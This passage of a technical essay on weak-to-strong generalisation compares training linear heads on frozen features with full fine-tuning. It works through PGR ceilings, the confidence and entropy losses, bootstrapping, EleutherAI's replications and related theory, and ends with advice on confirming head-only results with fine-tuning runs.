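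They report no head-only results for chess or reward modelling. Chess doesn't fit the method easily, because the model has to write out a move and a yes-or-no head can't do that. Reward modelling would have been simple. The fine-tuned reward models already give each of two answers a score from a linear head and predict which answer people prefer from the difference. If x₁ and x₂ are the frozen features of the two answers, the prediction is

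p = σ(w·x₂ − w·x₁) = σ(w·(x₂ − x₁))

A linear head for reward modelling is logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors. Unfortunately, nobody on the project published results for one, even though fine-tuned students did worst on reward modelling. We therefore can't tell whether a head-only study would have shown any sign of that failure.

Even on the eight tasks, the comparison changes both the supervisor's training and the student's. Suppose a head-only student improves on its supervisor from 60% to 66%, and a fine-tuned student improves on its own supervisor from 68% to 74%. The gains are equal, but the student's training may still matter. Fine-tuning the student could make it better at correcting mistakes, while fine-tuning the supervisor could make its remaining mistakes harder to correct. Separating the two effects requires training a head-only student and a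 fully fine-tuned student on the same weak labels.

### Heads on image features

In the image experiment, Burns and colleagues trained only the students' heads, while the supervisor, AlexNet, was a fully trained image classifier from 2012. They used AlexNet to label images from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, then trained the heads on 40,000 of these images and tested them on the other 10,000. The students' features came from two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without labels.

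| Student's features | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points are well beyond sampling noise. The training set had only about 40 images per category, and at AlexNet's accuracy only about 23 of them would have had the right label. The frozen features were still good enough for a head to improve on its supervisor.

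ImageNet's many categories may have raised the PGR. A classifier that mislabels a beagle could choose any of several other breeds, so "beagle" can remain the most common label for beagles even if more than half of the labels are wrong. On a yes-or-no task, there is only one possible wrong label for each example. The PGR of around 50% on ImageNet is therefore not a good predictor of the PGR on the language tasks.

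The experiment with DINO models and AlexNet's labels shows that a head-only student can beat a very different kind of supervisor. Burns and colleagues did not also fine-tune the DINO models on those labels, so the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning would have recovered more or less of the gap.

### How fine-tuning changes the features

The most informative comparison in the paper is about how well the features express the task. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using the same pretrained models, all of which involve correct labels:

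| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head on frozen features, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a new head on correct labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

When the labels are perfect, freezing the model lowers the score by ten points (first and last rows). Surprisingly, fine-tuning the model on labels that contain mistakes gave it features from which a head could learn the correct answers better than before, which closed six of those ten points (middle row).

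For example, suppose the final activations contain two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the correct answer is "yes" when they match. Neither number predicts the answer by itself, and a linear head on these features can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% whatever labels it trains on. The product ab would solve the task, but the frozen features don't include it. Fine-tuning can build this product inside the network, and doing so lowers the training loss even if a random quarter of the weak labels are wrong, because the product still predicts the other three quarters.

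Burns and colleagues found that the new head did noticeably better than the model fine-tuned on weak labels, and the same case suggests why. If the supervisor also tends to accept long answers, the fine-tuned model will learn to combine length with the product in its answers. A new head trained on correct labels can give length a weight of zero and keep the product. Burns and colleagues connect their result with earlier research on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased data gave very biased answers but had surprisingly strong linear representations of the right concept.

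A head-only run can't reproduce this improvement, because its features are fixed.

The 78% is not a weak-to-strong result, because the final head was trained on correct labels. The ten-point gap may also overstate how much freezing hurts performance in general, because the experiments used features only from the final layer. Features from the middle of the network, or from a combination of layers, might have raised the 72%. Burns and colleagues also did no run with uninformative labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weak labels and how much from training on the right kind of text.

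The original reward-modelling experiments suggest that training on a task's text without labels can help students learn from weak supervision. The models were first fine-tuned to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers, without the human ratings. Students that then trained on weak preference labels had a PGR about 10 to 20 percentage points higher, even measured against ceilings that had received the same extra training. These students were fully fine-tuned, so we don't know whether linear heads would benefit as much. But a researcher could adapt a model to a task's text once, freeze it, and use the resulting features with every supervisor.

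Burns and colleagues instead propose fine-tuning on weak labels first, then applying head-based weak-to-strong methods to the improved features. They didn't test the second step with weak labels. It may work poorly, because the fine-tuned features also represent the supervisor's mistakes more clearly, and a head trained on the same weak labels might relearn them.

It would also lose much of the compute saved by using frozen features. The new features depend on the supervisor, so the earlier sweep of 20 tasks and 10 supervisors would need 200 fine-tuning runs and 200 feature extractions. If all losses and seeds shared those features, the total would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 17 times less than fine-tuning all 4,000 students but 70 times more than extracting ordinary frozen features.

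Theorists disagree about how much it matters that the features change. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study reward models built from two-layer networks, in which the weak model specialises in one task and the strong model has pretrained features for many. They prove that the strong model learns the feature direction for the weak model's task when trained on the weak model's outputs. It also keeps its features for other tasks, whereas standard supervised fine-tuning can destroy them when they are correlated with the target task's features. In this account, learning the feature is central to weak-to-strong generalisation, and an analysis that starts with the right feature already in place omits it.

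*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* takes a position more favourable to heads. It argues that fine-tuning a large language model mostly changes the weights so little that a linear approximation describes the result:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θ are the pretrained model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and g(x) measures how much the output for example x would change with each weight. The output is then a linear function of fixed features, as in a head-only run, but the features are the entries of g(x).

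This makes linear theory relevant to fine-tuning, but it doesn't make training a head equivalent to full fine-tuning. For a model that ends in a linear head, the entries of g(x) that belong to the head's own weights are exactly the final activations. A head-only student can use only those entries, which are 4,096 out of about 8 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The ten-point gap that Burns and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with both accounts. If the linear approximation is good, the gap comes from the entries of g(x) that a head-only student can't use.

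### One student, two ceilings

The gap between 72% and 82% also affects how one calculates PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 64% and a head-only student scores 68%. With a head trained on correct labels as the ceiling,

PGR = (68 − 64) / (72 − 64) = 50%

With the fully fine-tuned model as the ceiling,

PGR = (68 − 64) / (82 − 64) = 22%

Both figures describe the same student. The 50% measures how much the student lost by training on weak labels instead of correct ones when only its head could be trained. The 22% measures how much of the model's demonstrated ability the student recovered. Even a head that scored 72%, losing nothing to the weak labels, would recover only 8 of the 18 points, or 44%.

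This makes it risky to compare the PGR of a head-only study with that of a fine-tuning study. Suppose the head-only student scores 70% and a fully fine-tuned student, trained on the same weak labels, scores 74%. If each is measured against its own ceiling, the head has a PGR of 75% and the fine-tuned student 56%, so the head looks better even though it is four points less accurate.

The head-only ceiling is the right one for comparing supervisors or losses within a head-only sweep, while claims about how much of the model's knowledge weak supervision can bring out need the fine-tuned ceiling. The fine-tuned ceiling doesn't depend on the supervisor, so reporting both takes only one fine-tuning run per task and student.

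### Methods that began with heads

Burns and colleagues used heads to try out ideas quickly, which gives another way to judge how well the two settings agree. They first obtained positive results for two of their main methods with heads, then moved on to fine-tuning:

| Method | With heads | With full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Positive early results | Median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap; slightly worse than plain training for small students |
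| Bootstrapping | Positive early results | Helped on chess, helped little on language tasks, no improvement in reward modelling |
| Entropy and squared confidence losses | Helped in preliminary tests | Generally did less well than the confidence loss |

They don't give numbers for the heads, so the table allows a comparison of directions but not of sizes.

The confidence loss is the clearest success. If p is the student's probability of "yes" and q is the weak label, the loss is

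L = (1 − α)·CE(p, q) + α·CE(p, p̂)

where CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target, and p̂ is the student's own prediction turned into a definite answer: 1 if p is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. For each batch, Burns and colleagues set t so that half of the examples are above it. The weight α rises steadily from 0 during the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

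Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so this is the same as ordinary training on a mixed label:

target = (1 − α)q + αp̂

Suppose the supervisor gives an example 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Plain training moves the student towards 0.3. The target is 0.65 when α is 0.5 and 0.825 when α is 0.75, so the student can keep answering "yes".

Once α reaches 0.5, the target can't fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's own definite answer, however confident the supervisor is. The loss therefore largely preserves the answers the student has formed by the end of the warm-up. This may be why the loss's effect depended so much on model size. A large student is probably right in most of its disagreements with a very weak supervisor, so keeping its answers helps, but a small student is right less often and may entrench its own mistakes. Burns and colleagues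 also saw little benefit, or some harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

The head-only chart has no results for the confidence loss, and the students in it don't seem to reach the sizes at which the loss worked best in fine-tuning. So although results from heads suggested a good method, there is no published evidence that they also showed where it would fail.

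The loss works somewhat differently on a head than in full fine-tuning. A fine-tuned student begins with the pretrained model's scores for "0" and "1", which give it some basis for disagreeing with its supervisor, whereas a new head learns the task only from the weak labels. A warm-up over 20% of training lasts less than half an epoch in two epochs of fine-tuning but 40 epochs in a 200-epoch head-only run, by which time the head may have fitted many of the supervisor's mistakes. Unlike penalised logistic regression, the loss also has no single best solution, because its target depends on the student's current answers. Heads with different starting weights can reach different answers, so a sweep that includes this loss needs several random seeds.

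The simpler losses reward confidence without turning the student's prediction into a definite answer. The squared version adds −(p − 0.5)² to the ordinary loss, and the entropy version adds −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]. Both are lowest when p is 0 or 1. (Burns and colleagues print the entropy loss without the leading minus sign. Anyone who minimised it in that form would push predictions towards 0.5.)

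Their main difference from the confidence loss is in how they treat undecided examples. The table below shows how hard each term pushes the student towards "yes", measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the head's output before σ turns it into a probability:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Confidence term | Entropy term | Squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
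| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The confidence term (with the threshold at 0.5 and before multiplying by α) has its strongest effect on examples where the student is almost undecided, while the other two losses have little effect on those examples. Nobody has shown that this explains the other two losses' weaker results in fine-tuning. But because the three losses behave differently, a good result for one of them with heads is only weak evidence for the others.

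Burns and colleagues also don't report how the simpler losses ranked against the confidence loss in the head-only tests. Heads gave the right ranking if the simpler losses did worse, but failed to separate a very good method from mediocre ones if they did equally well. Of the changes EleutherAI later tried with open models, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

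In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it levelled off with plain training, and the largest students benefited most.

Whether this helps depends on how PGR changes with the size of the gap. Take an invented supervisor at 40% and three larger models with ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%:

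| PGR of each small step | PGR of one large step | Final accuracy, three small steps | Final accuracy, one large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 58% | 43% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The first row resembles chess, where students recovered much more of the performance gap when they were close in size to their supervisors. The second exaggerates the pattern in the language tasks, where PGR stayed about the same or rose as the size gap grew. Burns and colleagues suggest that this difference between chess and the language tasks probably explains the uneven results.

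Heads were a less reliable guide to the effect of bootstrapping. The head-only experiments that Burns and colleagues describe were on language tasks, where full fine-tuning confirmed only a small improvement. The large improvement came on chess, for which there are no head-only results. Someone who relied on heads alone could have been too optimistic about bootstrapping on language tasks, and couldn't have known that it helped most on chess.

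Burns and colleagues also tried training a head on frozen features and then fine-tuning the whole model from there. The idea is that a new head makes large, arbitrary errors at first, and correcting them can damage the pretrained features in the layers below. Training the head first should avoid this. The method did no better than plain fine-tuning, possibly because their fine-tuned students already started from a sensible head. They tried this and several other methods without tuning each one fully, so the result is not conclusive.

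Burns and colleagues took methods that looked promising with linear heads and tried them in full fine-tuning, where one worked very well on language tasks and another helped only a little. They report no fine-tuning tests of methods that had failed with heads. The published results can therefore reveal methods that look better with heads than they turn out to be in fine-tuning, but not how often a head-only trial would lead a researcher to abandon an idea that would have worked in fine-tuning. One reason to expect that this would sometimes happen is that fine-tuning builds features from the weak labels.

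## Later comparisons, and when to confirm with full fine-tuning

EleutherAI later compared heads with fine-tuned students on each dataset, training both on the same weak labels. The original paper does not include this comparison. The fine-tuned students consistently beat their supervisor, while the heads did poorly on many datasets.

### Heads and fine-tuned students on the same labels

The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B. Both trained for three epochs with rank-8 LoRA, so the study doesn't include full fine-tuning. The 25 datasets included the 22 language tasks of Burns and colleagues, and 21 of them left a gap to recover. On all 21, the LoRA student had a higher AUC than its supervisor.

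EleutherAI then fitted logistic regression and nearest neighbours to activations from layer 16 of the pretrained Llama model, with the Qwen model's predictions as labels. Adjusting the regression's penalty or the number of neighbours can push the predictions towards the most prominent distinctions in the features. This should help if the correct answer is more prominent than the supervisor's mistakes, but both methods did poorly on many datasets and only occasionally beat the LoRA student. Some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI cut them off its chart.

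Changing the layer or the other settings didn't help much. On the datasets where logistic regression worked at all, it worked best with a penalty of about 0.01. Increasing the number of neighbours beyond 50 made results steadily worse on most datasets but better on a few.

EleutherAI also tried using heads to clean the weak labels before fine-tuning. In one version, it dropped the 10% of examples where the head's prediction differed most from the weak label. In another, it replaced all the weak labels with the head's predictions and trained the student on those. Both did worse than ordinary training on the weak labels.

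Filtering can improve the labels only so far. If 2,500 of 10,000 labels are wrong and filtering drops 1,000 labels, 600 of them wrong, label accuracy rises from 75% to about 79%. The dropped labels are also the ones that fit the student's features worst, so the student might not have learned many of those mistakes anyway. With relabelling, the head predicts labels for the same examples it was trained on, so it tends to reproduce the labels they already had.

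Among the changes that didn't involve heads, two rounds of having the student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of itself gave no consistent improvement. Neither an entropy loss nor training only on examples where the student's predictions were uncertain was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided sign test, which only counts wins, gives p ≈ 0.013. EleutherAI used two one-sided tests that also consider the size of each difference, and these gave weaker evidence, with p = 0.135 for a paired t-test and p = 0.079 for a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, and its p-value implies that the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse had an average rank of about 15 out of 21, so those differences were larger than most of the wins. The confidence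 loss may help on a typical dataset, but where it hurts performance, it tends to hurt by more than it usually helps. This is compatible with the original results, in which the confidence loss had little effect on models of roughly this size.

### Why the heads did worse than expected

Burns and colleagues described trends across models as "qualitatively similar". EleutherAI tested only one pair of models, so its results can't show whether heads reproduce a trend with model size. Both findings could be correct. There are also several differences in method, most of which nobody has tested separately:

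| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Features from layer 16, not the final layer | Tested: layers near the end did slightly worse |
| A badly chosen penalty | Tested: no value was clearly better |
| A fine-tuned supervisor, not a head | Untested |
| A fine-tuned ceiling, not a head | Untested, but cannot explain students that fell below their supervisor |
| Different models | Untested |
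| Scores on single datasets, not trends | Untested: no study reports both for the same set of runs |

The PGRs that EleutherAI cut from its chart were presumably negative. If so, those heads did worse than their supervisor, and their PGRs would have been negative with any valid ceiling.

The fine-tuned supervisor is a more plausible explanation, because it may be more accurate than a head trained on correct labels. EleutherAI doesn't report results for heads trained on correct labels, so it isn't clear whether the heads copied the supervisor's mistakes or couldn't represent the task. Training one extra head per dataset on the stored features with correct labels would distinguish these cases.

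A researcher could test the supervisor's role directly by training a second Qwen supervisor with only a linear head, then training both kinds of student on each supervisor's labels. If linear-head students succeed with the head-only supervisor but fail with the fine-tuned one, the supervisor explains the discrepancy. If they fail with both, the limitation is in the student.

I found no study of more recent open models that trains both linear heads and fully fine-tuned students on the same weak labels, though one may exist. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) trains students based on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Its two basic training methods are linear heads and prompt tuning, which learns extra input vectors. Both leave the pretrained weights fixed, so the study doesn't compare heads with full fine-tuning. Other comparisons include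 fine-tuning but use correct labels instead of weak ones.

### Comparisons with correct labels

One group of experiments replaces the weak supervisor with easy questions. People can often label easy cases reliably even when they can't label hard ones, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Their measure resembles PGR:

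supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are for the same model on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to its training data, and "unsupervised" means answering without any training examples.

With easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. Training on easy data with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the model, gave results in the same range on three of the four datasets. Hase and colleagues report that the conclusion also holds for linear heads. However, the heads and the QLoRA models were each trained on only 160 examples, which left little opportunity for QLoRA to build new features. The two methods might differ more with 10,000 examples.

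Some of their practical findings come from linear heads alone. On a set of science and maths questions, training on easy data with 10% wrong labels gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data with 20% wrong labels. A few fine-tuning runs could usefully check findings like this, because wrong labels may affect fine-tuning differently.

The difference between heads and fine-tuning can even change direction with the test data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trained image models on one kind of data, then tested them on similar images and on a different kind. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings. These are the average accuracies over six familiar and ten shifted test sets:

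| Training | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear heads did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The other two were designed to resemble the original data closely. When Kumar and colleagues used a model with poorer pretrained features, fine-tuning also did better on one of those eight (71% against 66%).

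A small example shows how fine-tuning can damage good features. Suppose a model has one feature, z = a·x₁ + c·x₂, and predicts v·z. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is 0 in all the training examples. Pretraining has found the right values, a = 1 and c = 1, and the head starts at v = 0.

Training only the head gives v = 1, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps changes v and a together and ends at about v = 0.79 and a = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the training error is zero. But c is still 1, because it doesn't affect the training error. For a new example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1. Training the head first avoids this, because it leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct.

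If weak labels have a similar effect, heads will perform worse than fine-tuned students on familiar data and better on shifted data. A head-only study that tests students on new datasets should therefore confirm those results separately with full fine-tuning.

### Using heads to predict fine-tuned results

Heads can be less accurate than fine-tuned models but still show which tasks fine-tuning will do well on. The best evidence from recent models is in Mehri and Schütze's (2026) *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took facts that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. "Europe" might become "crab" and "Asia" might become "zebra". They fully fine-tuned the model on some places without revealing the rule, then tested it on others. A model that learned "Paris, crab" should also answer "crab"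 for Munich.

Before fine-tuning, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the original answers, such as the continents, from the model's frozen activations. They repeated this for 70 kinds of fact in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy at 0.87 to 0.92. How well the pretrained model could recall the facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. After controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how common the names were, the classifier's accuracy still correlated with the fine-tuned model's at 0.70 to 0.82.

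The linear classifier also predicted some of the fine-tuned models' mistakes. In 21.5% of the errors, the fine-tuned model's wrong answer was among the classifier's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among the examples. The link is clear, but it doesn't explain most of the errors.

These results support using heads to rank tasks for current models. They are weaker evidence for using them to rank supervisors or losses, because the training labels were all correct and the 70 kinds of fact probably differed much more than two similar supervisors would. Xue and colleagues' whole-model experiments, in which pretrained features predicted the errors of fine-tuned students, are closer to that use.

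The study of pretraining checkpoints also compared linear classifiers with weak-to-strong students. The table shows how much of the variation in the students' accuracy each measure explained (R²) over the first 50 checkpoints:

| Model and task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Pretrained model's evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
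| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes that the linear classifier is the better predictor, which holds by R² in three of the four cases. Part of the correlation probably arises because both accuracies rise early in pretraining, so the classifier may not predict differences between finished models. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of its students. If they were heads on a frozen network, the table only compares heads with other heads and contains no information about fine-tuning.

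A simple ratio can summarise how close a frozen model comes to a fine-tuned one on each task. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses

(frozen − random) / (full fine-tuning − random)

where "random" is a baseline for a model without useful pretraining. With Burns and colleagues' averages of 72% for heads and 82% for fine-tuning, and 50% for guessing, the ratio would be 0.69. The frozen model in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* also trains its token embeddings, so the paper's own scores are not results for heads.

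### What a frozen student cannot learn

Recent theory explains how fine-tuning on faulty labels can give the student a feature it didn't have. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, each example contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both. Each class has its own hard signal, which can appear with a plus or a minus sign. A linear supervisor can't use a signal whose sign varies between examples, so its labels are no better than chance on examples that contain only the hard signal.

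The useful examples contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor labels them correctly from the easy signal, and the student uses those labels to match each hard signal to its class. The student is a small neural network with units that can respond to either sign, so it can learn the hard signal and then use it on examples without the easy one.

Suppose 40% of examples contain only the easy signal, 40% contain both and 20% contain only the hard one. The supervisor gets the first two groups right and half of the third, so its accuracy is 90%. A student that also learns the hard signal can reach 100%. A head on frozen features can too, but only if pretraining has already produced a feature that represents the hard signal regardless of its changing sign.

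Fine-tuning can also undo this gain. When the researchers continued training until the student fitted all the weak labels, its error returned to about the supervisor's level. So a fine-tuned student trained for too long may do no better than a head, even if it learned a useful feature along the way.

In Awano and Suzuki's theoretical setup, the strong model's pretraining has identified a small group of directions that contains the right one, and training on the weak model's outputs then finds it. The number of examples required grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the group, so s = 100 requires 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A strong model with frozen features can reweight them but can't turn them towards the right direction. The proof assumes that the strong model generates its own training inputs and that the training procedure transforms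 the weak labels in a particular way. The experiments use only synthetic data. The paper describes a possible mechanism, but nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning of language models works this way.

In the theory of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pretraining provides a starting direction and fine-tuning moves it. After T steps, the expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most about

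c·D₀ + (1 − c)·D∞

where D₀ is the limit on the distance at the start, D∞ is a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias and the step size, and c shrinks from 1 towards 0 as training continues. If D₀ is 0.6, D∞ is 0.2 and c has fallen to 0.25, the limit is 0.3. A feature that stayed frozen would remain at its starting distance.

The starting point still matters a lot. In a simulation, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the correct one. Students that started at 0.7 or above quickly overtook the supervisor, while one that started at 0.1 never did. This could explain why frozen features predict which tasks fine-tuning will do well on, even though a head can't match the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

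### Confirming a head-only result

Researchers who want to claim that a loss, a supervisor or a cleaning method will also work in fine-tuning can check this with a small set of fine-tuning runs. Claims that are only about frozen features don't need these runs.

Before fine-tuning starts, the researcher should write down a claim that the runs could contradict, such as "the confidence loss beats cross-entropy when the supervisor's accuracy is below 70%", and fix the tasks, models, stopping rule and measure of success. Otherwise, they could too easily find some combination whose results match those from the heads.

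The tasks and model pairs chosen for full fine-tuning should cover the range of head-only results, including large effects, no effect and negative effects. Noise will have inflated some of the best head-only results, so repeating only those with full fine-tuning would probably give smaller effects than the heads did. The fine-tuning runs should also include at least one method that failed with heads, in case it works with full fine-tuning.

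For the 4,000-run sweep described earlier, ten tasks, two supervisors and two losses require 40 fine-tuned students. Adding ten ceilings brings the total to 50 runs, just over 1% of the compute needed to fine-tune all 4,000 students. Results from far fewer tasks would be hard to interpret. In a two-sided sign test, winning on all five of five tasks gives p ≈ 0.06, while winning on nine of ten gives p ≈ 0.02.

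Both kinds of student should train on the same weak labels, and the researcher should report both a head-only and a fine-tuned ceiling. The strong model's accuracy without any training on the task is also a useful baseline. Hase and colleagues found that a large model with no supervision could greatly outperform a smaller model trained on correct labels. In such a case, a student could beat its supervisor without learning anything from the weak labels.

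The first thing to compare is the sign of each effect, which shows whether the student beats its supervisor and whether the same loss wins with both heads and fine-tuning. Next come the rankings of tasks, supervisors or methods, and then the sizes of the effects. For example, a new loss might change accuracy on four tasks by 4, 2, 1 and −1 points with heads, and by 9, 5, 2 and −3 points with fine-tuning. The signs and the ranking agree, so the head results correctly indicate where the loss helps, but they are a poor guide to how much, because the effects are two to three times as large with fine-tuning.

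Fine-tuning results are noisy too, so some runs should be repeated with a second random seed. If the task rankings from two fine-tuning seeds have a correlation of only 0.7, a correlation of 0.6 between heads and fine-tuning is about as good as one can expect. LoRA can replace full fine-tuning to save compute if the two agree on the first few tasks. When heads and fine-tuning show effects of opposite sign, changing one element at a time, such as the supervisor or the layer, can show why.

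Some models and tasks should remain unseen until the end, as GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks did in the original project. A head-only project can reserve its largest student and five of the ten tasks. Stored features make it easy to try every idea on every task, so this takes some discipline. The researcher should run the held-out tests once, after choosing the method, and report the results even if they contradict those from the heads.

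### Questions that need more than a head

A head produces a score, which can be used to choose between existing answers but doesn't show whether weak supervision helps a model write a better proof or program. Hase and colleagues used heads for multiple-choice questions, but mainly used prompting and QLoRA on the two datasets where the model benefited from writing out its reasoning.

Heads also can't test any method that acts on the model's weights. Examples are:

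- using LoRA with different ranks;
- penalising changes from the pretrained weights;
- training only some of the layers;
- fine-tuning the whole model after training the head.

Linear heads also can't show how weak supervision affects the model's other abilities, because training a head leaves the model unchanged. To test Awano and Suzuki's prediction that weak supervision preserves features for other tasks, a researcher has to update the features and then measure performance on those tasks.
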